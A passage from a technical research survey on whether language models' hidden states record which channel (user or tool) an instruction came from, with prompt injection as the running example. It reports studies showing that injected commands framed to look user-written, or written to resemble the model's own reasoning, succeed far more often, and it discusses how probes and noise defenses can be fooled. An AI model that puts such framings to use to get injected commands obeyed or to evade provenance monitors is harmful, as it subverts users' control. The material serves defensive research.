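| | Phrased as a request | Phrased as a document |
|---|---|---|
| User tag | 500 | 0 |
| Tool tag | 0 | 500 |

Suppose a toy hidden state has two coordinates. The first is 1 for the user tag and −1 for the tool tag, and the second is 1 for a request and −1 for a document. Every state in this log is then (1, 1) or (−1, −1), so a probe is always right here whether it uses the first coordinate, the second, or their average.

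When an email arrives under the tool tag but is phrased as a request, its state is (−1, 1). The probe that uses the tag classifies it correctly, the probe that uses style assigns it to the user, and the average of the two probes' outputs is zero. We could not determine which of these probes we had trained by adding more training conversations of the same kind. ICA would not help either, because all the states in those conversations lie on one line, so it could find only a blend of tag and style.

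Real logs contain exceptions, such as pasted emails. If 20 of the 1,000 tokens fell in the two empty cells, the correlation between tag and style would be 0.96. We could then estimate their separate effects by linear regression, but we would need about 13 times as much data to match the precision of a balanced table.

Putting the same texts under both tags balances the table and leaves 250 tokens in each cell. The states (−1, 1) and (1, −1) now occur in training, and only the probe that uses the first coordinate classifies all four cells correctly.

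Yu and colleagues balanced their prompts, with and without quotation marks, in the same way, and their strictest test also reverses the pairing between training and evaluation. For instance, a probe trained on unquoted instructions and quoted data must then classify quoted instructions and unquoted data, so it would fail if it relied on quotation marks.

Balancing separates the role only from the properties we balance. If the tool tag always came after a longer preamble, a probe could use position instead of style.

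### What predicting the next token determines

A vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so the next token supplies far more values of $u$ than the role tag does. Training text shows which token came next, and the hidden state doesn't determine it, because several continuations are usually possible. But the components are unlikely to be independent given the next token. The next token is an effect of the topic, the style and the role, and knowing an effect makes its causes dependent. Suppose "Dear" tends to come next when the style is formal or the topic is letter-writing. If "Dear" came next and the style was casual, the topic was probably letter-writing.

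Training on the next token still determines something about the hidden states, even without independence. A model assigns token $y$ after context $x$ the probability

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y')\big)},$$

where $f(x)$ is the last-layer state and $g(y)$ is a vector that the output layer stores for $y$. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, built on the theory of nonlinear ICA to give a short proof about such models. For any two tokens $a$ and $b$, the sums in the denominators cancel:

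$$\log\frac{p(a \mid x)}{p(b \mid x)} = \big(g(a) - g(b)\big)^\top f(x).$$

If a second model, with functions $f'$ and $g'$, gives the same probabilities, it gives the same log-ratios. Take as many pairs of tokens as the state has entries, and collect the differences between their output vectors as the columns of matrices $L$ and $L'$. Then $L'^\top f'(x) = L^\top f(x)$, and if both matrices are invertible,

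$$f'(x) = (L'^\top)^{-1} L^\top f(x).$$

The last-layer states of the two models are therefore the same up to a linear map. For example, suppose one model has two-entry states and output differences of (1, 0) and (0, 1), and its state for some context is (3, 1). The log-ratios are then 3 and 1. If the other model's differences are (2, 0) and (1, 1), its state for that context must be (1.5, −0.5) to give the same log-ratios.

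Roeder and colleagues call the invertibility requirement the diversity condition. A state with 4,096 entries needs at least 4,097 tokens, and a typical vocabulary is much larger than that. If the condition holds and a linear probe can read the role from one model's last layer, an equally accurate linear probe exists for the other model.

They also compared four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on about 2,000 sentences. The models' last-layer states were much closer to being linear maps of each other than their states at three earlier layers. But the four models' states have different dimensions, and the proof assumes equal dimensions.

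*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) removes both the equal-length assumption and the diversity condition. It identifies the part of the state space that affects the products $f(x)^\top g(y)$. Models with the same next-token probabilities agree on that part up to an invertible linear map, but their states can differ in any way outside it. Suppose a state has three entries but the output vectors differ only in the first two. The third entry then has no effect on any prediction, so one model could store the role there, another could store the role mixed with the topic, and a third could store nothing.

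They also prove that, under certain conditions, a linear property holds either in every model with a given next-token distribution or in none of them. In their example of such a property, a text is followed by a question asking whether it is in English, and a linear probe on the state before the question reproduces the probabilities of "yes" and "no" after it. We could instead ask whether the last instruction came from the user. If the result applied to this question, the probe would match the model's answer, which could still be wrong about the channel.

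These theorems require the two models to assign exactly the same probabilities. Marconato and colleagues note that real models may not match the distribution of their training text exactly, because a state of fixed length limits the distributions a model can represent, and because the formula gives every string a positive probability, although some strings never occur in real text. Almost equal probabilities are not enough. In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (2026), Nelson, Fumero and colleagues point to earlier work showing that two models can have a small Kullback–Leibler divergence between their next-token distributions and still have dissimilar last-layer states.

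Cai and Shi (2026), in *An Identifiability Theory of Masked Prediction*, found a related problem in models that fill in hidden tokens from visible ones. If the visible text always shows whether a passage is code or prose, a model can predict almost perfectly and still badly misestimate how common code is. Training on some examples with few or no visible tokens reduces this error. By the same reasoning, good predictions after a visible role tag would be little evidence that a model has learned how often each role occurs.

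### Layers before the last

States at earlier layers affect the next-token probabilities only through further nonlinear layers, so the proof by Roeder and colleagues does not cover them. Nelson and colleagues extend the theory to these layers, but only approximately. They split the network into a part $f$ that computes the state at some layer and a part $g$ that computes the output from it. They assume that training determines the output and that $g$ stretches or shrinks the distance between nearby states by a factor of at most $1+L$. The states of two trained models then agree, after a rotation, a reflection and a shift, to within

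$$\varepsilon = c_D\sqrt{2L + L^2}\;\Delta,$$

where $c_D$ and $\Delta$ do not depend on the model. The square root is about 0.14 for $L = 0.01$ and 1.73 for $L = 1$.

The case $L = 0$ shows why this works. If $g$ preserves every distance in both models, two texts are as far apart at the earlier layer as at the output. Both models have the same outputs, so the distances between their states at the earlier layer also match. Two sets of points with the same pairwise distances can differ only by a rotation, a reflection and a shift.

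Nelson and colleagues consider the main limitation of their work to be that the limit on stretching and shrinking is hard to test. The limit seems especially unlikely to hold for the role. If a middle layer represents the role but later layers discard it whenever it doesn't affect the next token, two states that differ only in role lead to nearly the same output. $g$ has then shrunk the distance between them almost to zero, which makes $L$ so large that the bound guarantees almost nothing.

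Where the bound is tight, the main remaining ambiguity is a rotation, which linear ICA can remove. Nelson and colleagues prove that after whitening (making the entries uncorrelated with equal variances) and ICA, the two models' states agree up to the order and signs of their entries, with an error of at most $K\varepsilon + K'\varepsilon^2$ for constants $K$ and $K'$. This holds even if the underlying variables are dependent, as long as ICA finds the same least Gaussian directions in both sets of states.

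The test used pairs of separately trained models and measured how far apart their states remained after different kinds of alignment, as a fraction of the diameter of the state space.

| Pair of models | Reordering only | ICA | Best rigid map | Best linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M (language) | 0.219 | 0.202 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| Masked autoencoder | 0.197 | 0.145 | 0.109 | 0.036 |
| ResNet-18 (images) | 0.382 | 0.312 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

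A masked autoencoder learns to reconstruct hidden parts of its input. For the pair of masked autoencoders, ICA closed 59% of the gap between reordering and the best rigid map, without using matched examples. For the language models, it closed only 25%. Even the best linear map left the two Pythia models 13% of the diameter apart, although Nelson and colleagues describe the linear alignment as excellent. They present the Pythia comparison as a test of the linear theorem for last layers, so it provides little evidence about a language model's middle layers.

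### Agreement between models and recovery of the true variables

Nelson and colleagues distinguish statistical identifiability, where retraining a model gives the same representation, from structural identifiability, where the representation matches the variables that generated the data. A representation can be statistically identifiable without being structurally identifiable. For example, if tag and style always coincided in the training conversations, two models might both represent the same blend of tag and style rather than each variable separately.

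The theorem on structural identifiability assumes that the data come from independent, non-Gaussian variables through a map that nearly preserves distances. It also requires the model to reconstruct its input perfectly, which a next-token predictor doesn't do.

They applied the idea to a masked autoencoder for microscope images of cells. These images vary with the laboratory and equipment as well as the biology, so the problem resembles separating a text's channel from its content. They trained classifiers to detect cells with an altered gene and tested them on plates of cells not used in training. For the gene MTOR, the AUROC was 0.663 on the original states, 0.690 after whitening, and 0.705 after whitening and ICA. Whitening followed by a random rotation gave 0.679, so the directions ICA found helped. The gain was small, however, and they did not test whether any component matched the laboratory.

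Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, connect the states of language models to true variables by assuming how text arises. In their model, discrete concepts $c$ generate both the context and the next token:

$$p(x,y) = \sum_c p(x \mid c)\,p(y \mid c)\,p(c).$$

The concepts can depend on one another in any way. Under the diversity condition and some further assumptions, the last-layer state is approximately

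$$f(x) \approx A\,\big[\log p(c = c_i \mid x)\big]_i + b,$$

where the list contains one entry for every possible combination of concept values. The approximation is good when the context and the next token together almost determine the concepts, and when different tokens imply nearly the same thing about them. These differences between tokens are also what $A$ is built from. If they were all zero, $A$ would be zero as well, and the state would contain no information about the concepts.

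The list can also be longer than the state. Five roles and twelve yes-or-no concepts have 20,480 combinations, too many to recover from a state with 4,096 entries by inverting $A$. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) argues that the state is approximately a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of individual concepts, and proposes a method to unmix them. In this example, there would be only 29 log-probabilities to recover.

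Both results concern the probability of a concept given the text. A genuine tag leaves no doubt about the channel, so the other channels have probability zero, and the logarithms of those probabilities are infinite. The theory is better suited to whether a passage is an instruction or data, which the text may leave uncertain.

Liu and colleagues tested a consequence of their theorem on 27 yes-or-no concepts, using examples that differed only in the concept being tested. In Pythia and Llama-2 models, each concept's probe aligned with the change that concept caused in the state, and much less with the changes other concepts caused. This is consistent with the theorem, but it doesn't show that the concepts were the variables that generated the text. They also trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder, a network trained to extract concepts without labels. The best-matching features had average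 correlations below 0.8 with the concept probabilities.

Liu and colleagues stress that even human annotators find it hard to write sentences that differ in only one concept. Role tags are an exception, because software can swap the tag without changing any words. Whether text serves as an instruction or as data is harder to isolate. To turn the email's command from data into an authorised instruction, we would have to change the user's request, which would also change the context from which the model computes its later states.

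## Whether the transformer's mixing destroys the source

Two recent theorems about how much a hidden state retains seem to conflict, but both can be right because knowing the text is not always enough to know which channel it came through. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different token sequences almost surely give different hidden states, so an exact state determines the text that produced it. Pant and colleagues argue that no decoder can recover provenance perfectly from a model's shared representations.

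### Why two prompts almost never share a state

The theorem covers the type of transformer behind today's chat models. A toy model shows the idea. Its tokens are numbers, and it uses two weights, $a$ and $b$, to compute the state $a x_1 + b x_2$. The prompts (1, 2) and (2, 1) give $a + 2b$ and $2a + b$, which are equal only if $a = b$. The weights that satisfy this condition form a line in the plane of possible weights. A line has no area, so weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution over the plane fall on it with probability zero.

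In a transformer, the smooth activation functions, the attention weights and the normalisation are all real-analytic functions of the model's weights $\theta$, meaning that near any point a power series gives their exact values. If $r(s;\theta)$ is the last-token state for prompt $s$, the squared distance between the states of two prompts is therefore real-analytic too:

$$h(\theta) = \|r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta)\|^2.$$

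A function like this is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. A single setting of the weights that separates the two prompts rules out the first case. If the prompts differ in their last token, Nikolaou and colleagues switch off everything except the token and position vectors. If they differ earlier, they make one attention head look almost entirely at the first difference. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the settings that fail to separate at least one pair also form a set with no volume.

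The proof also shows that gradient descent will not move the weights into the set that produces collisions, because a training step can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but cannot collapse a region with volume into a set without any. This argument treats weights as real numbers. von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, notes that clipped gradients and low-precision updates fall outside the theory. A designer could also create collisions on purpose by giving two tokens the same initial vector.

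Nikolaou and colleagues searched pretrained models for collisions, where two different prompts produce the same last-token state. They sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and code, compared about 5 billion pairs of states, and found no collisions. The smallest distance between two states in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 after the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 after the last layer. They then took the ten prompts whose states were closest, added every token in the vocabulary to each, and checked more than 343 billion pairs per model, again without finding a collision. Both tests cover only a tiny fraction of all possible prompts.

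### Recovering the text

SIPIT, the algorithm that Nikolaou and colleagues built on this result, recovers a prompt from the model's weights and one layer's state at every position. The first token's state depends on that token alone, so SIPIT tries candidate tokens until one reproduces the state. It then keeps that token fixed and repeats the search for the second, and so on. It uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first. For a text of $T$ tokens and a vocabulary of $|V|$, this takes at most $T|V|$ trials.

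SIPIT recovered all 100 test prompts exactly from GPT-2 Small. Each prompt had 20 tokens, and ten were random strings of tokens. SIPIT took 28 seconds on average, compared with more than an hour for trying candidates in random order. On versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to four bits, it recovered 50 ten-token prompts perfectly and tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary at each step.

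Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tested a slower variant on GPT-2 Small. At each position they adjusted a free vector until the model's state matched the target, then looked for a real token near that vector. With more optimisation steps and a longer list of candidates, the share of ten-token prompts recovered exactly rose from 66.9% to 97.5%. On the same 100 prompts, their two main settings scored 73% and 96%, and SIPIT scored 100%. Most of their errors involved very common tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma, whose initial vectors lie close together. They could detect a mistake without knowing the original text, because a wrong token did not reproduce the state.

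These experiments don't show that anyone can read a whole prompt from the pre-action token. With only that token's state, we can't check the prompt's tokens one at a time, as SIPIT does. For a 20-token prompt and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, SIPIT needs at most about a million trials, while a search over whole prompts could require about $10^{94}$. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for a single state to future work. A monitor already has the text, so it doesn't need to recover the prompt. The theorem matters for provenance because it implies that mixing by itself doesn't erase the text.

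### The lowest error any decoder can reach

Pant and colleagues use a standard result about telling two distributions apart. Suppose trusted and untrusted text are equally common, and let $p(z)$ and $q(z)$ be the densities of their hidden states. If a decoder answers "trusted" at the state $z$, it is wrong about the untrusted text there, which adds $q(z)/2$ to its error. If it answers "untrusted", it adds $p(z)/2$. The best decoder takes the smaller of the two at every point, so its error is

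$$P_e^* = \frac{1}{2}\int \min\big(p(z), q(z)\big)\,dz.$$

The smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half the distance between them. Both densities integrate to one, so

$$\int \min(p,q)\,dz = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\int |p-q|\,dz = 1 - \mathrm{TV}.$$

TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap at all. The lowest possible error is therefore

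$$P_e^* = \frac{1-\mathrm{TV}}{2}.$$

If two Gaussians have variance one and means $d$ apart, the best decoder puts its threshold halfway between the means, so its error is $\Phi(-d/2)$. For $d = 1$, the total variation distance is 0.38 and the error is 31%. For $d = 4$, the distance is 0.95 and the error is 2.3%.

A hidden state has many entries, and weak evidence about the source adds up across them. Suppose the state has 4,096 independent entries with variance one, and the means for the two sources differ by 1/16 in each entry. A decoder that uses one entry is wrong 48.8% of the time, barely better than guessing. The full means are $\sqrt{4096}/16 = 4$ apart, so a decoder that uses every entry is wrong only 2.3% of the time. Real entries are correlated, so the gain could be much smaller.

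The formula assumes that the two classes are equally common. If only 1% of the text is untrusted, a decoder that labels all text "trusted" has an error rate of 1% but never detects an attack.

Pant and colleagues provide enough data to compute the lowest possible error in identifying the source from an initial token vector. They compared system prompts with 50,000 user messages from UltraChat, a dataset of conversations, using the tokenizers of three models. The overlap between the two sets of token frequencies, $\sum_t \min(p_t, q_t)$, was between 0.52 and 0.55. The lowest error is half the overlap, so a decoder that sees one token's initial vector must be wrong at least 26% of the time, and even then it would be relying on differences in vocabulary.

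### When exact states determine the source

The two theorems fit together because an invertible map doesn't change the lowest error a decoder can reach, as we saw earlier with models A and B. So if every token sequence has its own state, the best decoder of exact states has the same error as the best decoder of token sequences. A sequence here means everything the model has processed up to the position we read, including the role tags.

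In the email case, the software puts a tool tag before the email. If outsiders cannot produce or remove real tags, the latest tag in the sequence always identifies the channel, so TV is 1 and the lowest possible error is zero. This holds even if the email copies the user's wording exactly.

Without reliable tags, the same sequence can come from two channels. Suppose an application joins the developer's text and the user's text with no marker between them, and the model receives "Summarise the text. Be brief." The developer may have written both sentences, or the user may have added the second. Identical tokens produce identical states, so no decoder can tell who wrote the second sentence. If half of the text in each channel came from a shared pool of messages, with the same frequencies, and the other half were unique to that channel, the total variation distance (TV) between the channels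 would be 0.5. The best decoder would then be wrong 25% of the time.

We can recover from a tag only the information it records. If a user types a sentence in one chat and pastes the same sentence from an email in another, both prompts have a user tag and may be identical, in which case we cannot recover who wrote the sentence. A command's authority can also depend on facts outside the prompt. If one user has approved a sender in the mail program's settings, another user hasn't, and neither prompt mentions this, two identical prompts can contain commands with different authority.

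Pant and colleagues' impossibility result holds only if the trusted and untrusted distributions overlap. They prove this for initial vectors, where the same word always has the same vector. For hidden states after attention, they explicitly assume the overlap, arguing that a model with fully separated states couldn't process user input in the same space as instructions. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem is a good reason to doubt this argument, because distinct prompts already have distinct states in working models, and states can be distinct without being far apart.

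They also argue that role markers are forgeable because they belong to the ordinary vocabulary, but this is true only of applications that don't neutralise typed markers. (The paper exempts architectures that carry an unforgeable source tag through every layer.)

So the impossibility result holds for initial vectors and for any setup where two channels can produce the same sequence, but it does not apply when the tags are reliable and the states are exact.

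### What the layer measurements support

To support the assumption about hidden states, Pant and colleagues compared 300 system prompts with 300 user messages in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They averaged the hidden states over each text and computed the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the two groups. Their kernel is near 1 for points that are close together and near 0 for points that are far apart, so MMD can range from 0 to about 1.41.

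| Layer | MMD | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.57–0.64 |
| 8 | 0.91 | 0.86–0.95 |
| 16 | 0.89 | 0.85–0.93 |
| 24 | 0.81 | 0.77–0.84 |
| 31 | 0.76 | 0.73–0.79 |

They conclude that the model partly separates instructions from user text in its early-middle layers, loses some of that separation later, and never separates them completely. But a low MMD doesn't show that two distributions overlap. Suppose every trusted state were 0 and every untrusted state were 0.1, in units of the kernel's width. A decoder could tell them apart without error, so TV would be 1, but MMD would be only about 0.1.

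For this kernel, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the total variation distance (TV), so the MMD of 0.91 at layer 8 means that TV is at least 0.64. Taken at face value, this implies that the best decoder of these averaged states is wrong at most about 18% of the time. Proving that the source can't be recovered would require a minimum error, which this result doesn't give.

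A bigger problem is that system prompts from public collections differ from user messages in topic, length and style as well as in source. The MMD is already two-thirds of its peak at layer 0, before any attention, when the vectors reflect only which words the texts contain. The later layers may only be separating long lists of rules from short questions. To isolate the source, Pant and colleagues would have had to put the same texts under different tags, as Ye and colleagues did for their probes.

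Averaging over a whole text also hides what happens at the individual positions from which the model acts. The decline after layer 8 may reflect a shift in the states to an arrangement that this kernel detects less well, rather than a loss of information.

### Differences too small to use

Even if trusted and untrusted texts always produce different states, the difference can be useless in practice. Suppose each state is a single number and both kinds of text are spread over the same range, but trusted texts give even multiples of 0.001 and untrusted texts give odd ones. A decoder that reads the third decimal place is always right, while a linear probe, which can only set a threshold, does little better than chance. If we round the states to two decimals, no decoder can do well.

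von Strauss makes the role of small differences precise. The margin $m$ of a set of prompts is the smallest distance between any two of their states. Prompts stay distinct as long as no state moves by more than $m/2$, and beyond that, two of them can end up in the same place. If we round each of a state's $d$ entries to a multiple of $\delta$, collisions are impossible as long as $\delta < m/\sqrt{d}$. For 4,096 entries and a margin of 0.62, the smallest last-layer distance that Nikolaou and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B, the step has to be below about 0.01. Coarser rounding might also be safe, because the condition allows for the worst case.

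On prompts drawn from 100,000 texts, von Strauss found no collisions at full precision or when he rounded the states to eight bits. At four bits, 1,713 pairs collided in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most of them in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found none in models with four-bit weights, but they did not round the states.

He also reports that states become less sensitive to token changes in longer prompts. This would be worrying for provenance, because a role tag is only a few tokens in a context that may contain thousands. But his measure divides the distance between two states by the number of positions at which the prompts differ. Two randomly chosen prompts differ almost everywhere, so the ratio would fall with length even if the distance stayed the same. In his data, the margins stayed fairly stable. To measure how much a role tag moves the state in a long prompt, we would have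 to change only the tag.

Some prompts do become hard to distinguish. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proves that certain pairs of different sequences give last-token states that are arbitrarily close, and that low-precision number formats make this worse. The model then cannot respond differently to the two sequences, which leads to mistakes in tasks such as counting and copying. This is compatible with injectivity, because the distance can shrink towards zero without reaching it.

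With finite precision, some long prompts must produce the same last-token state. A state with 4,096 entries of 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits, while a token from Llama-3.1's vocabulary of about 128,000 takes 17 bits to specify. Beyond roughly 3,900 tokens, there are more possible prompts than possible states. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) uses a similar count to bound the number of output sequences that a finite-precision model can produce from prompts of a given length. The count doesn't imply that the source is lost, since recording which of five roles an instruction came from takes less than three bits.

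We can apply the error formula to the margin by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every entry. Two fixed states at a distance $D$ then become two Gaussian clouds, and the lowest possible error in telling them apart is $\Phi(-D/(2\sigma))$. For states 0.62 apart, the error is 2.3% when $\sigma$ is 0.155 and 31% when $\sigma$ is 0.62.

A decoder's knowledge of the noise can matter as much as the amount of noise. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, added noise to hidden states to stop an eavesdropper from identifying the text. In Mistral-7B, one carefully shaped kind of noise cut an attacker's success rate to 7% when the attacker simply picked the nearest candidate. An attacker who knew the noise's shape and discounted the noisiest directions identified the right text every time. A weak probe's failure on the same states would therefore have wrongly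 suggested that the noise had destroyed the information.

Bell also found noise that did hide the text. A trained decoder exactly recovered 94% of GPT-2's prompts from clean states and none from states with this noise added. However, none of the 1,536 noise settings Bell tested combined moderate privacy with moderate usefulness to the model.

A prompt may be recoverable in theory even when most search methods fail to find it. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) therefore calls a model invertible only if someone can find an inverse in practice. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) give an example using a model's outputs instead of its hidden states. They used a system prompt to tell a model to love a certain animal, then had it generate lists of numbers. In theory, with unlimited data and for almost all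 model weights, the original system prompt fits the outputs better than any other. Seven standard search methods never recovered a prompt that named the animal. Hu and colleagues' own method found one in 18 of 20 runs, though not in the original words.

### Text written to look trusted

An attacker can choose text whose states lie close to trusted ones. Pant and colleagues extend the error formula to this case. Let $\delta^*$ be the smallest total variation distance that an attacker with a given budget can achieve between trusted and untrusted text. Against that attacker, the best decoder's error is at least $(1-\delta^*)/2$. They expect $\delta^*$ to fall as the budget grows but don't prove it.

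Suppose trusted states are normally distributed with mean 0, ordinary untrusted states are normally distributed with mean 4, and both have variance 1. The best threshold is 2, with an error of 2.3%. If an attacker rewrites the untrusted text so that the mean of its states falls to 1, a defender who knows this can move the threshold to 0.5, but the error is still 31%. With the old threshold, the error would be 43%.

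The injectivity theorem covers all prompts up to the context limit at once, so in exact arithmetic even an attacker who knows the weights cannot write text that produces exactly the same state as a different prompt. If the tags are also unforgeable, $\delta^*$ stays at 1 and the bound on the error is zero. With rounding, noise or a weak probe, however, the attacker may only need to make the two states close. The collision tests used sampled text and single added tokens, not text optimised to bring two states together, so they give little indication of how close an attacker could get.

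Pant and colleagues require that a model's control decisions, such as whether to call a tool, stay the same when someone re-encodes or rewords untrusted text without changing its meaning. In their main theorem, they conclude that no mechanism within the shared pipeline can guarantee this, because untrusted text reaches the states that determine these decisions, the source cannot be recovered perfectly, and training can cover only finitely many versions of a text.

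The proof relies mostly on its point about finite training, which would apply even if the source were perfectly readable. Correct behaviour on the tested versions doesn't guarantee correct behaviour on the rest, so training on examples cannot certify a model against every rewording. But it doesn't follow that the requirement fails for some untested version, because the model might generalise correctly.

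In their own behavioural test, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct refused the harmful request under all five injection techniques, so the test found no failure of control. The injected text did change the length and phrasing of the refusals, which shows that it affected the computation.

### Several instructions in the same states

An agent's states usually have to represent several instructions at once. In *PRISM*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) trained a system to list them. The system takes the states of the last 128 tokens of a model's response from a single layer. A learned map turns these states into input vectors for a lightly adapted copy of the same model, which writes a list of instructions. After ordinary supervised training, reinforcement learning rewards the system for each instruction it finds and penalises it for listing any that aren't there.

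Gressel and colleagues tested PRISM on 1,000 prompts to Qwen3.5-9B. Their main measure was coverage, the share of the prompt's instructions that appear in the list, as judged by another language model. They also blocked the response tokens from attending to the prompt while recording the states, and asked GPT-5.5 to infer the instructions from the response text alone.

| Type of prompt | PRISM | PRISM, attention to prompt blocked | GPT-5.5, response text only |
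|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 0.977 | 0.930 | 0.919 |
| Role, style and format rules | 0.761 | 0.481 | 0.444 |
| Hidden objectives | 0.646 | 0.328 | 0.461 |
| Prompt injections | 0.685 | 0.412 | 0.536 |
| Average | 0.767 | 0.538 | 0.590 |

Only about 2% of the listed instructions were unsupported. Average coverage was 0.772 on three public collections of prompt injections, with almost 25,000 examples in total.

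When attention to the prompt was blocked, PRISM did slightly worse on average than GPT-5.5 did using the response text, so much of PRISM's advantage seems to depend on information that attention brings from the prompt. But PRISM was not trained on blocked states, which may explain some of the drop.

For security, the injected command matters more than the rest of the list. PRISM recovered it in 67.6% of cases, compared with 53.6% for GPT-5.5. Before reinforcement learning, PRISM recovered it in only 52.0%, so the advantage depended on its training as well as on access to the states. Gressel and colleagues had selected prompts for which Qwen followed the injection, but PRISM also recovered about 62% of the harmful instructions in a separate collection of 1,500 harmful requests, where Qwen never complied. The states can evidently represent an instruction that the model doesn't carry out.

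PRISM's training labels record what the prompt asked for, but not which channel each instruction came through or whether the model followed it, so PRISM doesn't decode provenance. In the email case, a perfect list of instructions would contain "summarise the email" and "delete the database" without showing which came from the user. PRISM also needs many states. Its coverage rose steadily as the number of response tokens grew from 16 to 128, so we can't tell from these results how many instructions we could recover from the pre-action token alone.

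*Patches of Nonlinearity* (Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues, 2026) studied hidden states that each contained one instruction, such as one asking whether an animal can fly. Each state came from the instruction's last token in the 1-billion or 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2. A linear probe identified the task from these states with more than 98% accuracy across 200 rewordings of each instruction.

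They then ran the model on the question with a filler token in place of the instruction, and copied the saved states into the filler's position. Copying the states of two layers together often helped the model more than the sum of the gains from copying each layer's states alone. For the flying task, layers 3 and 7 were one such pair. The statistical test covered only the ten best combinations for each task, so it doesn't show that most pairs of layers interact this way.

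This interaction is between two layers that represent the same instruction, not between two instructions, but it shows that linearly readable states can have effects that don't add. An experimenter who replaced the state at one layer might see little change and wrongly conclude that that layer didn't represent the instruction.

When two instructions share a state, a decoder also has to match each one to its channel. Suppose the state were a plain sum of four vectors, one each for "summarise", "delete", "user" and "tool":

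$$h = v_{\text{summarise}} + v_{\text{delete}} + v_{\text{user}} + v_{\text{tool}}.$$

The sum would be the same if the user had asked for the deletion and the email for the summary. We could decode both instructions and both channels perfectly and still not know which instruction came from which channel. The state preserves the pairing only if part of it depends on the combination of instruction and channel. The injectivity theorem implies that the exact states of a real model differ between the two cases, but neither Gressel and colleagues nor Bigoulaeva and colleagues tested whether the difference is large enough to decode.

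## What probes trained to read the source learn

Ye and colleagues made the most direct attempt so far to decode the channel by training role probes. They took 250 passages of ordinary web text, each up to 1,024 tokens long, and wrapped every passage in each of the studied model's five role tags. This gave about 1,250 sequences per model, or 1.28 million tokens. At each layer they fitted a logistic regression that predicts the probability of each role from a token's hidden state. They call the probability of the user role a token's Userness and that of the reasoning role its CoTness, after "chain of thought". Systemness, Assistantness and Toolness are defined the same way.

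The probes read only the passage's own tokens, not the tags. Ye and colleagues also had to stop the probes from using position. Many models place their reasoning inside the assistant's turn, which pushes the final answer further from the start, so the researchers added random filler before the other roles to put them at similar positions. They accepted a probe only if it was accurate on unseen web text and identified the roles in real, correctly tagged conversations. Accuracy on the web text is enough to show that a linear probe can identify the tag when the text is neutral.

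### When style and tag disagree

Ye and colleagues used a short conversation about growing tomatoes between a user and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness, while the user's text averaged 3% and the assistant's answers 5%. When they removed every tag, the reasoning still averaged 83%. When they put the whole conversation inside user tags, the reasoning averaged 85% CoTness and 2% Userness, and the assistant's answers averaged 92% Assistantness and 1% Userness.

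For a broader test they took the user messages from 200 real conversations and had each of four models write its own replies. They ran the conversations once with the correct tags and once with everything inside tool tags, as if it had all come from a web page. These are the average scores of the users' messages:

| Model | Userness, user tags | Userness, tool tags | Toolness, user tags | Toolness, tool tags |
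|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 0.0% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 3.8% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 5.3% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 4.1% | 19.5% |

If the tag alone determined the score, Userness under tool tags would be close to zero. It stayed between 76% and 88%.

The scores also track which attacks work. Ye and colleagues hid the same command in web pages and varied only the text around it, using 212 different frames, some of which said the command came from the user. They measured Userness on the command alone. Over 1,000 attempts against gpt-oss-20b, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest. Even among frames that declared the same role, an increase of ten percentage points in Userness was associated with about 1.8 times the odds of success, so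 the difference was not just due to frames that claim to quote the user making better attacks.

In a second experiment, text written to resemble the model's own reasoning averaged 79% CoTness, compared with 68% for the model's genuine reasoning. Rewriting the same argument in plainer prose cut its CoTness to 29%, and the attack's success rate fell from 61% to 10%. These correlations are strong, but showing that the model uses the direction the probe found requires intervening on the activations.

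### What the scores imply about the tag

Ye and colleagues conclude that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space", meaning in the model's activations. Their results support a weaker claim. To see why, suppose that the tag adds a vector $a$ to a token's state and the phrasing adds a vector $b$:

$$h = t\,a + s\,b.$$

Here $t$ is 1 for the user tag and −1 for the tool tag, and $s$ is 1 for text phrased like a user's, −1 for text phrased like a document, and 0 for neutral text. A linear probe with weights $w$ gives the score

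$$w \cdot h = t\,(w \cdot a) + s\,(w \cdot b).$$

In neutral text $s$ is always zero, so training on it does not constrain $w \cdot b$. Because style doesn't vary, the probe learns neither to use it to predict the tag nor to ignore it.

For example, let $a = (1, 0)$ and $b = (2, 1)$, and compare the probes $w = (1, 0)$ and $w' = (1, -2)$. A positive score means "user".

| Tag | Phrasing | State | Score of $w$ | Score of $w'$ |
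|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | neutral | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Tool | neutral | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 |
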